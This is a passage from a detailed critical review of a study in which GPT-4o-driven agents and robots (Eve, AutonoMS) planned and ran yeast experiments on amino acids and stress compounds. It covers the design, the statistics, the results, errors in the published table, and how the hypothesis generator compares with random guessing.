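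The two arginine doses, 0.1 mM and 5 mM, are harder to defend. The later analysis estimates the effect of arginine per millimolar, which amounts to fitting a straight line to the logarithm of growth against dose. On that line, 0.1 mM is almost the same as no arginine, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the wells with 5 mM. The experiment can't show whether 1 or 2 mM would have had as large an effect.

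Other plans spaced their doses differently. According to the labels in Brunnsåker's thesis, the low dose of glutamate was half the high dose in the spermine experiment and a tenth of it in the formic acid experiment. The hypotheses don't explain this difference, which may only reflect variation in GPT-4o's answers.

### Testing a shortage by adding more

The caffeine rule is about yeast with too little arginine. The direct test would be to lower the arginine inside ordinary yeast and see whether the cells resist caffeine better. The robots couldn't do this, because ordinary yeast makes its own arginine, so leaving it out of the medium doesn't create a shortage. As Gower explains, the group therefore restricted the system to experiments that raise the level of an amino acid. The hypothesis became that more arginine would make yeast less resistant to caffeine.

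Three of the seven experiments tested a hypothesis in reverse:

| Link found by the software | What the robots added | Predicted effect on resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Low arginine with high caffeine resistance | Arginine | Lower |
| Low glutamine with low acetic acid resistance | Glutamine | Higher |
| Low arginine with low lithium resistance | Arginine | Higher |

The reversal is not logically valid. Rain makes a street wet, but a street can also be wet without rain if somebody has washed it. Reversing a hypothesis about amino acids is safe only if resistance keeps changing in the same direction as their supply rises from shortage to excess.

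Ordinary yeast may already have all the arginine it can use against lithium, so the failed lithium experiment does not show whether a shortage of arginine makes yeast more sensitive to lithium. In the caffeine experiment, growth fell further when the robots added arginine, as predicted, but this does not show that yeast short of arginine would resist caffeine better.

King's group had already avoided this problem in the inositol experiment, where Eve grew a strain that cannot make inositol, so the amount in the medium controlled the supply. With a strain that cannot make arginine, the robots could have tested a shortage of arginine as well as an excess. But all seven experiments used the same reference strain, and the agents planned the experiments for that strain.

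### Several plans and one choice

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The system used this variation to generate several versions of the explanation and plan. The selecting agent then picked one for its relevance to yeast physiology, its safety and its faithfulness to the context. The diagram of the system in Brunnsåker's 2025 thesis shows only a planner and a converter, without a separate selecting agent.

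Choosing among several plans helps avoid random errors. If each plan independently has a 30% chance of a careless mistake, such as a missing control, the chance that all four plans contain one is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, so the selecting agent will nearly always have a sound plan available. But if GPT-4o is wrong about how much caffeine yeast can tolerate, all four plans may be wrong in the same way, and the selecting agent is unlikely to notice because it is the same model.

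Brunnsåker gives another example of how a prompt can guide the choice: "select the hypothesis likely to be the most informative". He also describes how one could calculate this instead of asking a language model. In information theory, a result with probability p carries

I = −log₂ p

bits of information, so a surprising result is worth more than an expected one. The system could estimate the average information from each possible experiment, divide it by the cost, and choose the experiment with the highest ratio.

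Suppose one experiment costs $300 and is equally likely to succeed or fail. It yields 1 bit of information on average, or 0.33 bits per $100. Another costs $100 and has a 90% chance of success. It yields only 0.47 bits on average because its result is easier to predict, but it would be the better choice because it yields more information per dollar.

Brunnsåker thought the work was too small in scale to need this calculation and relied on prompting instead. That is reasonable for a handful of experiments, but the first robot scientist, which compared the expected costs of its experiments in 2004, chose them more rigorously than the Chalmers system does.

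### A file that software can check

Once a person had approved the selected plan as safe, the converting agent turned it into JSON, a text format in which every value has a label. A program can look up a value by its label without having to interpret a sentence. For the caffeine experiment, part of such a file might look like this (the labels are invented, but the compounds and concentrations are real):

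```
{
  "stressor": {"name": "caffeine", "mM": 5},
  "supplement": {"name": "L-arginine", "mM": [0.1, 5]},
  "negative_control": {"name": "L-alanine", "mM": 5},
  "predicted_resistance": "decreased"
}
```

The system checked the file against the original hypothesis and the laboratory context. If the file failed any check, the agent wrote it again, up to three times. A second attempt often fixes errors such as a missing value or the wrong compound. According to Gower, the approach was workable partly because the system could verify the model's output symbolically before the robots started.

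Brunnsåker warns that language models may invent entities, misread the context or propose experiments that are "syntactically correct but scientifically infeasible". Software checks can easily catch an invented compound, because it will not be on the list of stocks. A plan with the right compounds but a bad dose is much harder to catch, because it can still be correctly formatted.

### From the file to the plate

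The caffeine file describes eight kinds of well. The yeast gets no added amino acid, 0.1 mM arginine, 5 mM arginine or 5 mM alanine, each with or without caffeine. Brunnsåker and colleagues gave each hypothesis its own plate, with up to ten wells of each kind, or 80 in total, plus some without yeast to measure the background.

A well's position on the plate can affect growth. Wells near the edge, for example, tend to lose more water. If all the caffeine wells were along one edge, the effect of evaporation would look like that of caffeine. Brunnsåker mentions several standard remedies, including random placement and the Latin square, in which each treatment appears once in every row and column. The Chalmers system used PLAID, a program that designs plate layouts.

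Other software then combined the layout with the list of stock solutions to work out how much liquid the robot had to move, and from where to where. The basic calculation is

volume of stock = target concentration × volume of well ÷ concentration of stock

Suppose a well holds 100 microlitres and the caffeine stock is 50 mM. To reach 5 mM, the robot must add 5 × 100 ÷ 50 = 10 microlitres. With a 100 mM arginine stock, it needs 5 microlitres for the high dose but only 0.1 for the low dose, which is too little to measure reliably, so it would need a weaker stock. It also has to add water to the wells that receive smaller volumes, so that the nutrients are equally diluted in every well. These volumes are invented. The real instructions listed a source, a destination and a volume for each transfer, and the system passed them to the program that controls the laboratory's Hamilton liquid-handling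 robot.

GPT-4o's last output was the JSON file, which ordinary programs converted into these instructions. The analysis software later read the concentrations from the same file, so nobody had to retype them and risk a mistake. The system also saved the contexts, prompts and explanations in its graph database, where a researcher can trace a strange dose back to the answer that introduced it.

### Where GPT-4o struggled

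Brunnsåker and colleagues report that the models "struggled somewhat" during testing with hypotheses that combine several conditions, misinterpreting how the conditions fit together and getting the direction of the effect wrong. The researchers do not say how often this happened.

If a hypothesis predicts that proline protects yeast exposed to lithium and acetic acid at the same time, the experiment needs wells that contain both stressors. A plan that puts lithium in some wells and acetic acid in others would test two different hypotheses, and no later analysis could fix that. A mistake about the direction of an effect is easier to correct. If GPT-4o had predicted that arginine would protect yeast from caffeine, the robots could still have filled the same wells, and only the verdict would have been wrong. But such a mistake is easy to miss because the experiment looks sensible.

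Even in simple hypotheses, the direction was easy to confuse, because it depends on both the sign and the wording of the rule, and some predictions then have to be reversed. A few lines of ordinary code could work out the direction without error.

Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based agents, which follow instructions written by a programmer, could have replaced the language models in some steps. They used language models because these made the system quick to build and change, while rule-based agents take time and expertise to develop and test. This is a good practical reason, but it limits what the experiments show about GPT-4o. Every experiment had a stressor, a supplement and a control, so a fixed template with a table of suitable doses might have produced equally good plans, but the researchers did not compare the two. They also did not report a trial of GPT-4o without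 the logical rules, which would have tested their claim that the combination is more reliable.

GPT-4o may have been more useful for explaining the hypotheses. It suggested biological mechanisms for them, which neither the rules nor the regression could supply. A mechanism can lead to further experiments. For instance, if the model proposes that yeast converts a supplement into a protective compound, the laboratory can add that compound directly or test a strain that cannot make it. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that they made too little use of these suggestions and call them a promising subject for research.

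Language models have improved a lot since August 2024. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a later OpenAI model designed experiments, interpreted the data and formed new hypotheses for the next round. The robots belonged to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and people mostly prepared and loaded materials. As at Chalmers, software checked that each design was properly specified. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest trying newer models on the combined hypotheses, or making the agents consult the database directly, but they tested neither. Their trouble with combined conditions is therefore evidence about GPT-4o, not about the models available when the study appeared.

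Even with a stronger model, it is hard to judge whether a plan is good before running it. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, calls experimental design a "hard-hard problem" because a good design is difficult both to produce and to verify. Her team simplified the task by using a protein that glows green, which gives a quick and unambiguous result. The Chalmers robots, by contrast, had to grow yeast for 20 hours and then measure what was inside the cells.

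## What the robots did and how results were judged

Eight of the nine hypotheses were tested in the laboratory, each on its own plate. The caffeine plate had 80 wells of yeast and went through the same steps as the other seven.

### Twenty hours in Eve

The Hamilton liquid-handling robot filled the plate from stock solutions made with sterile water. The growth medium contained sugar, a nitrogen salt and ampicillin, an antibiotic that kills bacteria but not yeast. The plate then spent 20 hours in Eve. A program called Overlord ran Eve's robotics and instruments, using instructions that software had already generated from a few settings, such as the growing time. A plate reader measured each well's optical density using 600-nanometre light.

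The analysis software first excluded any well whose AUC, final reading or fluctuation over time was more than three times the typical distance from the median. This removes wells spoiled by a bubble or a failed transfer, though it could also remove wells with a real but unusual response. Because the plate and the medium block some light, the software also subtracted the average reading of the three nearest wells without yeast. It then smoothed the remaining curves and calculated the AUCs used in the rest of the analysis.

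### Stopping the cells' chemistry

Living cells keep making and using metabolites, so their contents would change before the mass spectrometer could measure them. A second liquid handler, called a Bravo, therefore transferred each sample into an equal volume of methanol at −80 °C, which is cold enough to nearly stop the cells' reactions. A centrifuge then spun the samples for ten minutes to collect the cells at the bottom, and the system discarded the liquid above them.

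The Hamilton robot then added 150 microlitres of boiling 80% ethanol to each well and shook the plate on a hot block for two minutes to release the small molecules from the cells. Air pressure pushed the liquid through a filter with 0.2-micrometre pores, which held back the debris. In 2023, Brunnsåker and colleagues identified sample processing as a bottleneck in metabolomics, so automating these steps matters for running many experiments. People still carried some plates between machines.

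The published method includes no step for washing the cells before extraction. Any growth medium left among the cells would contain the supplement, which the instrument would measure as if it had come from inside them. The amount left over was probably small, because measured glutamate did not clearly rise even in wells given 10 mM of it.

### Identifying a molecule by its mass and shape

A mass spectrometer can measure only charged molecules, or ions, so it first gives each molecule a charge, often by adding a proton. It then measures the ion's mass-to-charge ratio. Glutamine and lysine, both supplements in these experiments, have almost the same mass. With one added proton, glutamine has a ratio of 147.08 and lysine 147.11, a difference that a good instrument can detect.

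Leucine and isoleucine are harder to distinguish because they consist of the same atoms in different arrangements and therefore have exactly the same mass. The Chalmers instrument therefore also uses ion mobility, which *Computational tools and algorithms for ion mobility spectrometry-mass spectrometry* (2024) describes as a way to separate molecules with indistinguishable masses but different structures. Before the instrument measures their mass, the ions drift through a tube of gas. A bulky ion hits more gas molecules than a compact one of the same mass and charge, so it takes longer to get through. Software converts the drift time into a collision cross-section, which is roughly the area the ion presents to the gas.

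The system identified metabolites by comparing their masses and cross-sections with a library of compounds from the Yeast9 model. Many molecules may share a mass, but fewer also share a cross-section. A match still doesn't prove a molecule's identity. *Strategies for Improving Multiomic Metabolite Identifications* says that cross-sections identify molecules "putatively", and leucine and isoleucine, for example, have the same mass and similar shapes. Brunnsåker and colleagues also used computer predictions for some of the library's amino acid cross-sections, where nobody had published a measurement.

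### AutonoMS and the scale of the data

A program called AutonoMS ran the mass spectrometer. King's group developed it for the newer robot scientist described in *Genesis*. The manufacturer's software is designed for a person to use, so AutonoMS operates it by imitating mouse clicks and menu choices. It works through a table of samples, splits the instrument's long recording into one file per well, and calibrates the drift times against ions with known cross-sections. It then measures the area of each metabolite's peak, which reflects how many of its ions reached the detector. Peak areas can show that one sample contains more arginine than another, but they don't directly give a concentration.

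In *AutonoMS*, Reder, Bjurström and colleagues (2024) tested the program on a yeast extract and completed 368 injections in 38 minutes. The program produced results for a set of pure chemicals in 25 minutes, compared with an hour for the manufacturer's workflow. These tests bypassed the cartridge that the 2026 study used to separate metabolites from the rest of the sample, so the speeds may not apply to that study.

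For the 2026 study, software generated the table of samples from the experimental protocol and put the injections in random order, so that a gradual loss of sensitivity in the instrument would not look like an effect of one treatment. The table also included regular injections of a reference extract, which people had prepared from yeast grown under standard conditions, so any change in those readings had to come from the instrument. Injections of pure solvent showed whether traces of one sample were carrying over into the next.

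Brunnsåker and colleagues report 976 injections, of which 336 were quality controls. That leaves 640, which matches eight plates of 80 wells each. The samples covered 52 conditions, which were combinations of 21 nutrient compositions and eight treatments (the seven stressors and no stressor). Eight plates with eight kinds of well would give 64 conditions, but some, such as untreated yeast, appeared on more than one plate. All the yeast was the reference strain without the HO gene.

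The samples contained different amounts of cell material, partly because the yeast grew better in some wells than in others. The software corrected for this by comparing each sample with the reference extract. For example, if most metabolites in a sample are at half their reference levels but arginine is at its full reference level, the sample probably contains half as much cell material as the reference. The software therefore doubles every value, and arginine comes out at twice its reference level. The correction assumes that most metabolites have not really changed, which is less safe for yeast under severe stress.

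### From growth curves to percentages

To estimate the interaction effect, the software fitted one equation to the wells on a plate. The labels on a chart in Brunnsåker's thesis show which terms it contained:

log AUC = b₀ + b₁T + b₂c + b₃Tc + b₄N + b₅TN + error

T is 1 for wells with the stressor and 0 for the others, c is the supplement's concentration in mM, and N is 1 for wells with the negative control. The baseline b₀ is the logarithm of the AUC for untreated yeast. The error is whatever the other terms don't explain in a particular well.

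In the invented example near the start, untreated yeast had an AUC of 10, the stressor reduced it to 5, and adding the supplement reduced it further to 2.5. Suppose that the supplement's dose was 5 mM, and that a negative control left the stressed yeast at 4.5. The coefficients would be:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Value | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | Stressor alone | −0.693 | −50% |
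| b₂ | Supplement alone, per mM | 0 | 0% |
| b₃ | Interaction of stressor and supplement, per mM | −0.139 | −13% |
| b₄ | Negative control alone | 0 | 0% |
| b₅ | Interaction of stressor and negative control | −0.105 | −10% |

A coefficient b corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (eᵇ − 1). For the interaction with the supplement, b is −0.139, so each additional millimolar multiplies the AUC by e^(−0.139) ≈ 0.87, a drop of 13%.

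These percentages compound with each additional mM. The interaction reduces the AUC by 13% per mM, so at 5 mM it multiplies the AUC by 0.87⁵, or about 0.5. This is a reduction of about 50%, not the 65% that multiplying 13% by five would give. Similarly, a gain of 10% per mM becomes 61% at 5 mM.

The negative control has only one dose, and its percentage applies to that whole dose. Comparing the −13% in the table directly with the −10% would make the supplement and the control look almost equally harmful, although at 5 mM the supplement's interaction effect is five times as large. The fair comparison is in a row of the group's charts that scales the supplement's effect to the control's dose.

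Using logarithms has a drawback when a stressor nearly stops growth. If the AUC of badly stressed yeast rises from 0.2 to 0.4, that is a 100% increase in the model. The same rise of 0.2 in healthy yeast with an AUC of 10 is only a 2% increase. Small errors in the readings, or in the background that the software subtracts, can therefore produce very large percentage changes for the harshest stressors.

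### Resampling the wells

A different set of wells would have given slightly different coefficients. The usual formulas for this uncertainty assume that the errors are symmetrical and equally large in every group. Measurements of stressed cultures often violate these assumptions, so the researchers used a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty from the data themselves.

For a plate with 80 usable wells, the software draws 80 wells at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some wells appear two or three times in the new set and others not at all. The software refits the equation to this set and records the coefficients. It does this 5,000 times, drawing a new set each time. The middle 95% of each coefficient's values form its confidence interval.

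The same 5,000 values give a p-value, which estimates how often chance alone would produce an effect at least this large. The usual method is to count the values that fall on the opposite side of zero from the estimate, double the count and divide by 5,000. If the estimated interaction were negative but 40 of the resamples gave a positive value, p would be 80/5,000, or 0.016. The group counted an effect as significant if p was below 0.05.

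### Testing whether the supplement reached the cells

A change in growth supports the proposed explanation only if the amino acid also rose inside the cells. Brunnsåker and colleagues tested this separately with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the order of the measurements, not their exact sizes. Suppose ten wells received arginine and ten did not. The test ranks all 20 by their arginine level. If adding arginine had no effect on that level, the chance that the ten supplemented wells would rank as the top ten would be one in 184,756.

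A few extreme readings can't dominate such a test, but it also gives little information about the size of the change. A consistent 5% rise could pass as easily as a tenfold rise.

The comparison used only wells without the stressor, so it can show that arginine accumulates in healthy yeast. But the hypothesis concerns yeast exposed to caffeine, which might take up less arginine or use it faster. The mass spectrometer analysed the stressed cultures too, so the same comparison could be made for them. The measurements were also taken only once, after 20 hours, and by then cells could have absorbed the supplement and converted it into something else.

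Some amino acids may also have been harder to measure than others. In the 2024 test, Reder and colleagues found that readings became much less consistent at peak areas of around 10,000, because too few ions reached the detector. In Brunnsåker's thesis, the scale on the arginine chart runs to 300,000, but the glutamate scales stop at 20,000 for the spermine experiment and 8,000 for the formic acid experiment. The instrument was set up differently in 2024, so the numbers may not be directly comparable. Still, failing to detect a rise in glutamate is probably weaker evidence than failing to detect one in arginine would have been.

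The group also tested whether all the metabolites together could be used to predict which of the eight kinds of well a sample came from. Brunnsåker's thesis gives F1 scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.62 for the three experiments it illustrates. Guessing among eight equally common groups would score about 0.13, so the metabolites carry information about the treatment. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the analysis showed "clear separation", but the software made many mistakes. Some were perhaps unavoidable, since yeast given 0.1 mM arginine may hardly differ from yeast given none.

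### How much the p-values can support

The analysis of each plate produced p-values for five coefficients, so the eight plates produced 40, not counting those for accumulation. Even if none of the effects were real, about two of the 40 would, on average, fall below 0.05 by chance. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe no correction for this in the paper itself and put the full statistical tables in a supplement.

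If the published p-values are uncorrected, a simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For just the eight interactions between a stressor and its supplement, the threshold would be 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Arginine with caffeine, glutamate with formic acid, and lysine with sucrose have p-values below 0.001 and would pass. Glutamate with spermine, reported as below 0.01, could pass or fail. Glutamine with acetic acid and aminoadipate with formic acid, reported as below 0.05, would probably fail. Bonferroni is a strict correction, and one could argue that the aminoadipate experiment should count separately because it came later. But the glutamine and aminoadipate results need repeating more than the others.

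The test for specificity has a different weakness. The software tested separately whether the supplement's effect and the control's effect differed from zero, which doesn't show that the two effects differ from each other. Suppose the supplement reduces growth by 40%, with a confidence interval from 10% to 60%, and the control reduces it by 25%, with an interval from a 50% reduction to a 5% increase. Only the supplement's effect is significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the true effects could be equal. The software could have tested the difference directly from the same 5,000 resamples, but the published method doesn't include this.

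A larger problem is that each hypothesis was tested on only one plate. The ten wells of each kind were separate cultures, which the group calls biological replicates, but they shared the same stock solutions, machines and 20 hours. If the arginine stock had been twice as strong as its label, every well with arginine would have received the wrong dose. The bootstrap could not reveal this, because every resample would come from the same wells. Its confidence intervals describe how much wells vary within a plate. Gower describes such cultures as sensitive, so results might vary more between plates run on different days.

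Untreated yeast grew on all eight plates, so its growth curves could indicate roughly how much plates differ. Brunnsåker and colleagues have made the raw data public, so others could check this and apply their own corrections for multiple tests. Testing whether arginine makes caffeine more harmful on another plate, or in another strain of yeast, would take new experiments.

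## The first seven hypotheses and their results

Arginine did make caffeine more harmful, as the software had predicted. It was the only one of the seven amino acid experiments in which both halves of the hypothesis held: the supplement rose inside the cells, and resistance changed in the predicted direction. Brunnsåker and colleagues report these results:

| Supplement and stressor | Predicted resistance | Interaction per mM | Interaction at the control's dose | Negative control | Supplement rose in cells? |
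|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Arginine, caffeine | Lower | −19.0% | −65% at 5 mM | Alanine, −31.6% | Yes |
| 2. Glutamate, spermine | Lower | −4.6% | −38% at 10 mM | Alanine, +45.5% | Not clearly |
| 3. Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | +9.5% | +148% at 10 mM | Alanine, +486% | Not clearly |
| 4. Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | −4.3% | −36% at 10 mM | Leucine, −36.9% | Not clearly |
| 5. Lysine, sucrose | Lower | +8.9% | +135% at 10 mM | Valine, +22.5% | Yes |
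| 6. Arginine, lithium | Higher | Little effect | Little effect at 5 mM | Alanine, −15.9% | Yes |
| 7. Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Little effect | Little effect at 20 mM | Alanine, −38.6% | Yes |

A minus sign means the yeast resisted the stressor less well than the separate effects would predict. The column for the control's dose shows the effect per millimolar compounded over that dose.

### Arginine and caffeine

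Caffeine at 5 mM cut the AUC by 53.4%, leaving 46.6% of normal growth. Arginine alone was mildly harmful, at 2.5% per mM, so 5 mM of it multiplied growth by 0.975⁵, or about 0.88. If the two harms were independent, yeast given both would reach

0.466 × 0.88 = 0.41

or 41% of normal growth. The interaction takes off a further 19.0% per mM, which at 5 mM multiplies growth by 0.81⁵, or about 0.35:

0.41 × 0.35 = 0.14

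According to the fitted model, yeast given both caffeine and arginine grew about 14% as much as untreated yeast, roughly a third of the growth expected from their separate effects (p < 0.001 for the interaction). Arginine inside the cells also rose at the higher dose (p < 0.01).

Alanine, the negative control, also made caffeine more harmful, by 31.6% at 5 mM. Brunnsåker and colleagues take the smaller size of this effect as confirmation that arginine's effect is specific. But on the logarithmic scale that the model uses, alanine had a little over a third of arginine's effect, so some of arginine's effect may come from adding amino acids in general.

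Nitrogen might even account for all of arginine's effect. The robots would have had to add 20 mM of alanine to supply as much nitrogen as 5 mM of arginine. If alanine's effect compounds in the same way as arginine's, that dose would cut growth in caffeine by 1 − 0.684⁴, or 78%, which is more than the 65% for arginine. This explanation is unlikely, because the calculation extrapolates well beyond the dose the robots used and the medium already contained plenty of nitrogen. But ruling it out would have required wells with 20 mM of alanine, which the control did not include.

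### Glutamate with spermine and with formic acid

Spermine is a small molecule that cells make but that harms them in excess. According to the labels in Brunnsåker's thesis, the robots used 1 mM of it with 5 or 10 mM of glutamate. Glutamate alone increased growth slightly, but not significantly. Together with spermine it was harmful, with an interaction of −4.6% per mM of glutamate (p < 0.01), or about −21% at 5 mM and −38% at 10 mM.

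Alanine instead made the yeast 45.5% more resistant (p < 0.05), so a general effect of amino acids cannot explain the harm from glutamate. The spermine result rules out this explanation more clearly than the caffeine result does, although the interaction with spermine is weaker.

However, glutamate inside the cells did not rise. Brunnsåker and colleagues call the hypothesis "partially consistent" with the data and suggest that a downstream metabolite is the real cause. That is plausible, because a cell that converts glutamate as fast as it takes it in would show no rise. But the same explanation could fit any supplement that changes growth without accumulating, so it needs a separate test. The mass spectrometer recorded other metabolites in the same samples, and the group could look for one that rises with added glutamate and is associated with poor growth in spermine.

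Alanine also lowered glutamate inside the cells (p < 0.001). The software had linked high glutamate to low spermine resistance, so a compound that lowered glutamate and increased resistance fits its hypothesis rather well. The paper reports both changes without connecting them.

With formic acid, the software again predicted that glutamate would make the yeast less resistant. Glutamate instead made them more resistant, by 9.5% per mM (p < 0.001), or about 148% at 10 mM. It had harmed yeast under another stressor, so its effect depends on the stressor.

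The control helped far more. At 10 mM it raised growth in formic acid by 486%, almost cancelling the effect of the acid. If multiplying growth by 5.86 almost restored it to normal, formic acid alone must have left no more than about 17% of normal growth. By the same calculation, 10 mM of glutamate would bring it up to 42% at most. A recovery from 17% to nearly normal is large in absolute terms, so the high percentage isn't just an artefact of the yeast barely growing in the acid.

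Whether this control was alanine or arginine, it relieved the stress much better than the amino acid the software had picked, so the group counts the glutamate effect as non-specific. Brunnsåker and colleagues also note that Zeng and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that glutamate influences tolerance of formic acid. The experiment was still useful because its metabolite data suggested the follow-up hypothesis about aminoadipate.

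### Glutamine with acetic acid, lysine with sucrose

The software's hypothesis was that glutamine would protect yeast against acetic acid. Glutamine instead reduced growth in the acid, with an interaction of −4.3% per mM (p < 0.05). The leucine control reduced growth in acetic acid by 36.9% at 10 mM (p < 0.01). Scaled to the same dose, glutamine's effect is −36%, almost the same as leucine's.

Glutamine did not accumulate significantly, so Brunnsåker and colleagues again infer that a downstream metabolite reduces resistance. The leucine result makes this inference weaker than it was for spermine. If leucine is equally harmful, something common to both amino acids, such as the work of importing them into a cell already under stress, would explain the growth data as well as a metabolite made from glutamine would.

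The most interesting wrong prediction concerned lysine. The stressor was 30% sucrose (300 grams per litre), which causes hyperosmotic stress by drawing water out of the cells. The software had linked high lysine to low resistance, so it predicted that extra lysine would harm the yeast. Instead, lysine protected the yeast, increasing growth by 8.9% per mM (p < 0.001), which more than doubles growth at 10 mM.

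Valine, the control, also helped, but only by 22.5% at 10 mM (p < 0.05). Lysine's second nitrogen atom does not explain the difference here, because doubling the dose of valine, which has one, would give a gain of only about 50% (1.225²), far short of lysine's 135%. The level of lysine inside the cells also rose at the highest dose (p < 0.05). Apart from its direction, this result passed every check that the arginine and caffeine result passed, and the comparison with the control was more convincing.

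A faulty vacuole could be the common cause, as in the rapamycin example. The vacuole stores lysine and helps yeast adjust to water loss, so a strain with a faulty one might have an abnormal lysine level and cope badly with concentrated sugar, even if the lysine did no harm.

### Arginine with lithium, proline with lactic acid

Lithium chloride at 100 mM cut the AUC by 84.6% (p < 0.001), leaving plenty of room for a rescue, and the software predicted that arginine would provide one. Arginine rose inside the cells at the higher dose (p < 0.05), but resistance barely changed. This negative result is more informative than it would have been if the arginine had never accumulated. The experiment used only one plate, but it suggests that extra arginine does not protect ordinary yeast from lithium.

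The alanine control complicates interpreting the result, because alanine lowered the arginine inside the cells (p < 0.05) and also made the yeast less resistant to lithium, by 15.9% at 5 mM (p < 0.05). Alanine seems to have accidentally created a mild version of the arginine shortage in the original rule, which would predict this drop in resistance.

The pattern was the same with spermine, where alanine lowered glutamate and resistance changed in the direction the software's rule implies. Two such cases are suggestive, but alanine may affect resistance in many other ways, and the accumulation tests used only unstressed yeast. The caffeine result also fits this pattern badly. The rule for caffeine linked low arginine to high resistance, so a dose of alanine that lowered arginine should have helped the yeast, but it harmed them. Brunnsåker and colleagues report no fall in arginine on the caffeine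 plate, although the strain and the dose of alanine were the same as on the lithium plate. Either the fall was too small to detect reliably, or the plates differed.

A control is poor if it changes the metabolite under study. The software could avoid this problem by checking its metabolite data and choosing a different amino acid for later experiments.

The test of proline and lactic acid was the least informative. The software predicted that proline would protect the yeast, but it had little effect on the outcome. Proline did accumulate, according to the paper's summary table. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that both proline and the alanine control "affected growth dynamics moderately", but only alanine's effect was significant (−38.6% at 20 mM, p < 0.001). Their wording leaves unclear whether alanine slowed growth in general or only in combination with lactic acid.

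### Mismatches in the published table

The summary table in the published paper marks each change as a plus or a minus, and two of its rows don't match the text.

In the table's row for glutamate and formic acid, the signs for the predicted and observed effects on resistance are both reversed. The predicted effect is printed as a plus, although the hypothesis in the same row is that more glutamate leads to *less* resistance. The observed effect should be a plus, since the text reports an interaction of +9.5% per mM, but the table has a minus. The printed signs are correct for the next row, on glutamine and acetic acid, so somebody may have copied them from there.

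The row for glutamine and acetic acid has the right signs for resistance but a different error. It shows glutamine accumulating as predicted, whereas the text reports no significant accumulation, and the paper's discussion lists this hypothesis among three in which the supplement failed to accumulate. The entry for accumulation should be the table's symbol for an inconclusive change.

A footnote to the table adds to the confusion. It traces the aminoadipate hypothesis to data from hypothesis 4, which concerns acetic acid, but the text traces it to hypothesis 3, which concerns formic acid. The text must be right, since aminoadipate was meant to protect against formic acid. Perhaps the hypotheses had different numbers in an earlier draft.

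None of this changes the tally of predictions. The formic acid row still shows a mismatch between prediction and result when both signs are reversed. However, the number of supplements that accumulated is five in the table and four in the text. The formic acid error matters most to readers who use only the table, because they would conclude that glutamate makes formic acid more toxic.

### How a random generator would have scored

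According to the text, two of the seven supplements changed resistance in the predicted direction (arginine with caffeine, glutamate with spermine). Three had a significant effect in the opposite direction, and two had little effect. Judging this score requires knowing how well a generator that paired amino acids and stressors at random would have done.

A randomly generated hypothesis succeeds if the amino acid interacts with the stressor and the guessed direction happens to be right. The negative controls give a rough idea of how often amino acids interact with stressors. The regression had found no link for any of these controls, so if it were good at finding amino acids that matter, most of them should have had little effect.

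All seven controls had a significant effect, counting the ambiguous one with lactic acid, compared with five of the seven supplements. At a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, four controls and four supplements had a significant effect. The effect sizes are also similar. At equal doses, the supplement had the larger effect with caffeine, spermine and sucrose, and the control had the larger effect with formic acid, lithium and lactic acid. The two effects were equal with acetic acid.

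This result casts more doubt on the hypothesis generator than any other in the study, and the paper does not discuss it. Brunnsåker and colleagues stress that most of their experiments revealed significant interactions, but the amino acids that the software had set aside as irrelevant also produced them. Brunnsåker's thesis lists among its biological findings that "many amino acids" interact with common compounds in this way. That seems right, since yeast in a medium without amino acids may well respond to several millimolar of almost any of them. Finding an interaction is therefore weak evidence that the software chose the pair well.

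Each hypothesis also predicted the direction of the interaction, which a random guess would get right half the time. The system was right in two of the seven experiments. Random hypotheses would be right in about three or four if nearly every pair interacts, as the controls suggest, and in two or three if five in seven pairs interact.

With so few experiments, the score can't show that the generator is useless either. Five of the interactions were significant, and two of these went the right way. The chance of so low a score depends on how accurate the generator really is:

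| True accuracy on direction | Chance of two or fewer right out of five |
|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 50% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 6% |
| 90% | 1% |

The results therefore count against a generator that is right 80% or 90% of the time, but not against one that is modestly better than chance. Even a perfect score would have been inconclusive, because random guessing would get five out of five about 3% of the time. To distinguish an accuracy of 70% from chance with reasonable confidence, the group would need about 40 significant interactions, which at the same rate means more than 50 plates, or about eight weeks of work at one plate a day. That would be a reasonable use of a robot laboratory, since the answer would indicate whether the other 1,900 or so hypotheses are worth testing. The seven experiments used hypotheses with high weights, so if these do no better than chance,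 there is little reason to expect more from those with low weights.

Some crude rules would have done at least as well on these data. Always predicting that the supplement does harm would have got three of the five directions right. Predicting that it acts in the same direction as the control amino acid would have got four right. Both the supplement and the control did harm with caffeine and acetic acid and helped with formic acid and sucrose. They had opposite effects only with spermine. The second rule is not a fair comparison, because nobody knows the control's effect before the experiment, and random guessing would do at least as well about 19% of the time. But its score suggests that the direction depends more on the stressor than on which amino acid the robots add. The regression is designed to find links with particular amino acids and is poorly suited to finding an effect that many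 of them share.

A proper baseline would be a second set of experiments with the same doses and analysis, but with amino acids and stressors drawn at random from the laboratory's stocks and random predictions about direction.

Scientists usually learn something from wrong predictions too, as the lysine result shows. But that finding owes more to the experiment than to the hypothesis, because a laboratory that paired lysine with sucrose for no reason would have found the same thing.

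### How much was already known

In the university's announcement, Wik writes of "new biological discoveries". The abstracts of the paper and of the 2025 preprint by Brunnsåker and colleagues both call the interaction between glutamate and spermine "novel". The paper's discussion more cautiously describes several of the interactions as "previously underexplored". The paper's abstract does not mention the hypothesis about arginine and caffeine, although it fared better than the one about glutamate and spermine.

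Brunnsåker and colleagues consider the interaction between arginine and caffeine uncharacterised. They think it probably works through TORC1, a group of proteins that promotes growth when nutrients are plentiful. Biologists had reported by 2006 that caffeine inhibits TORC1 in yeast, and other work closely links arginine to TORC1 activity.

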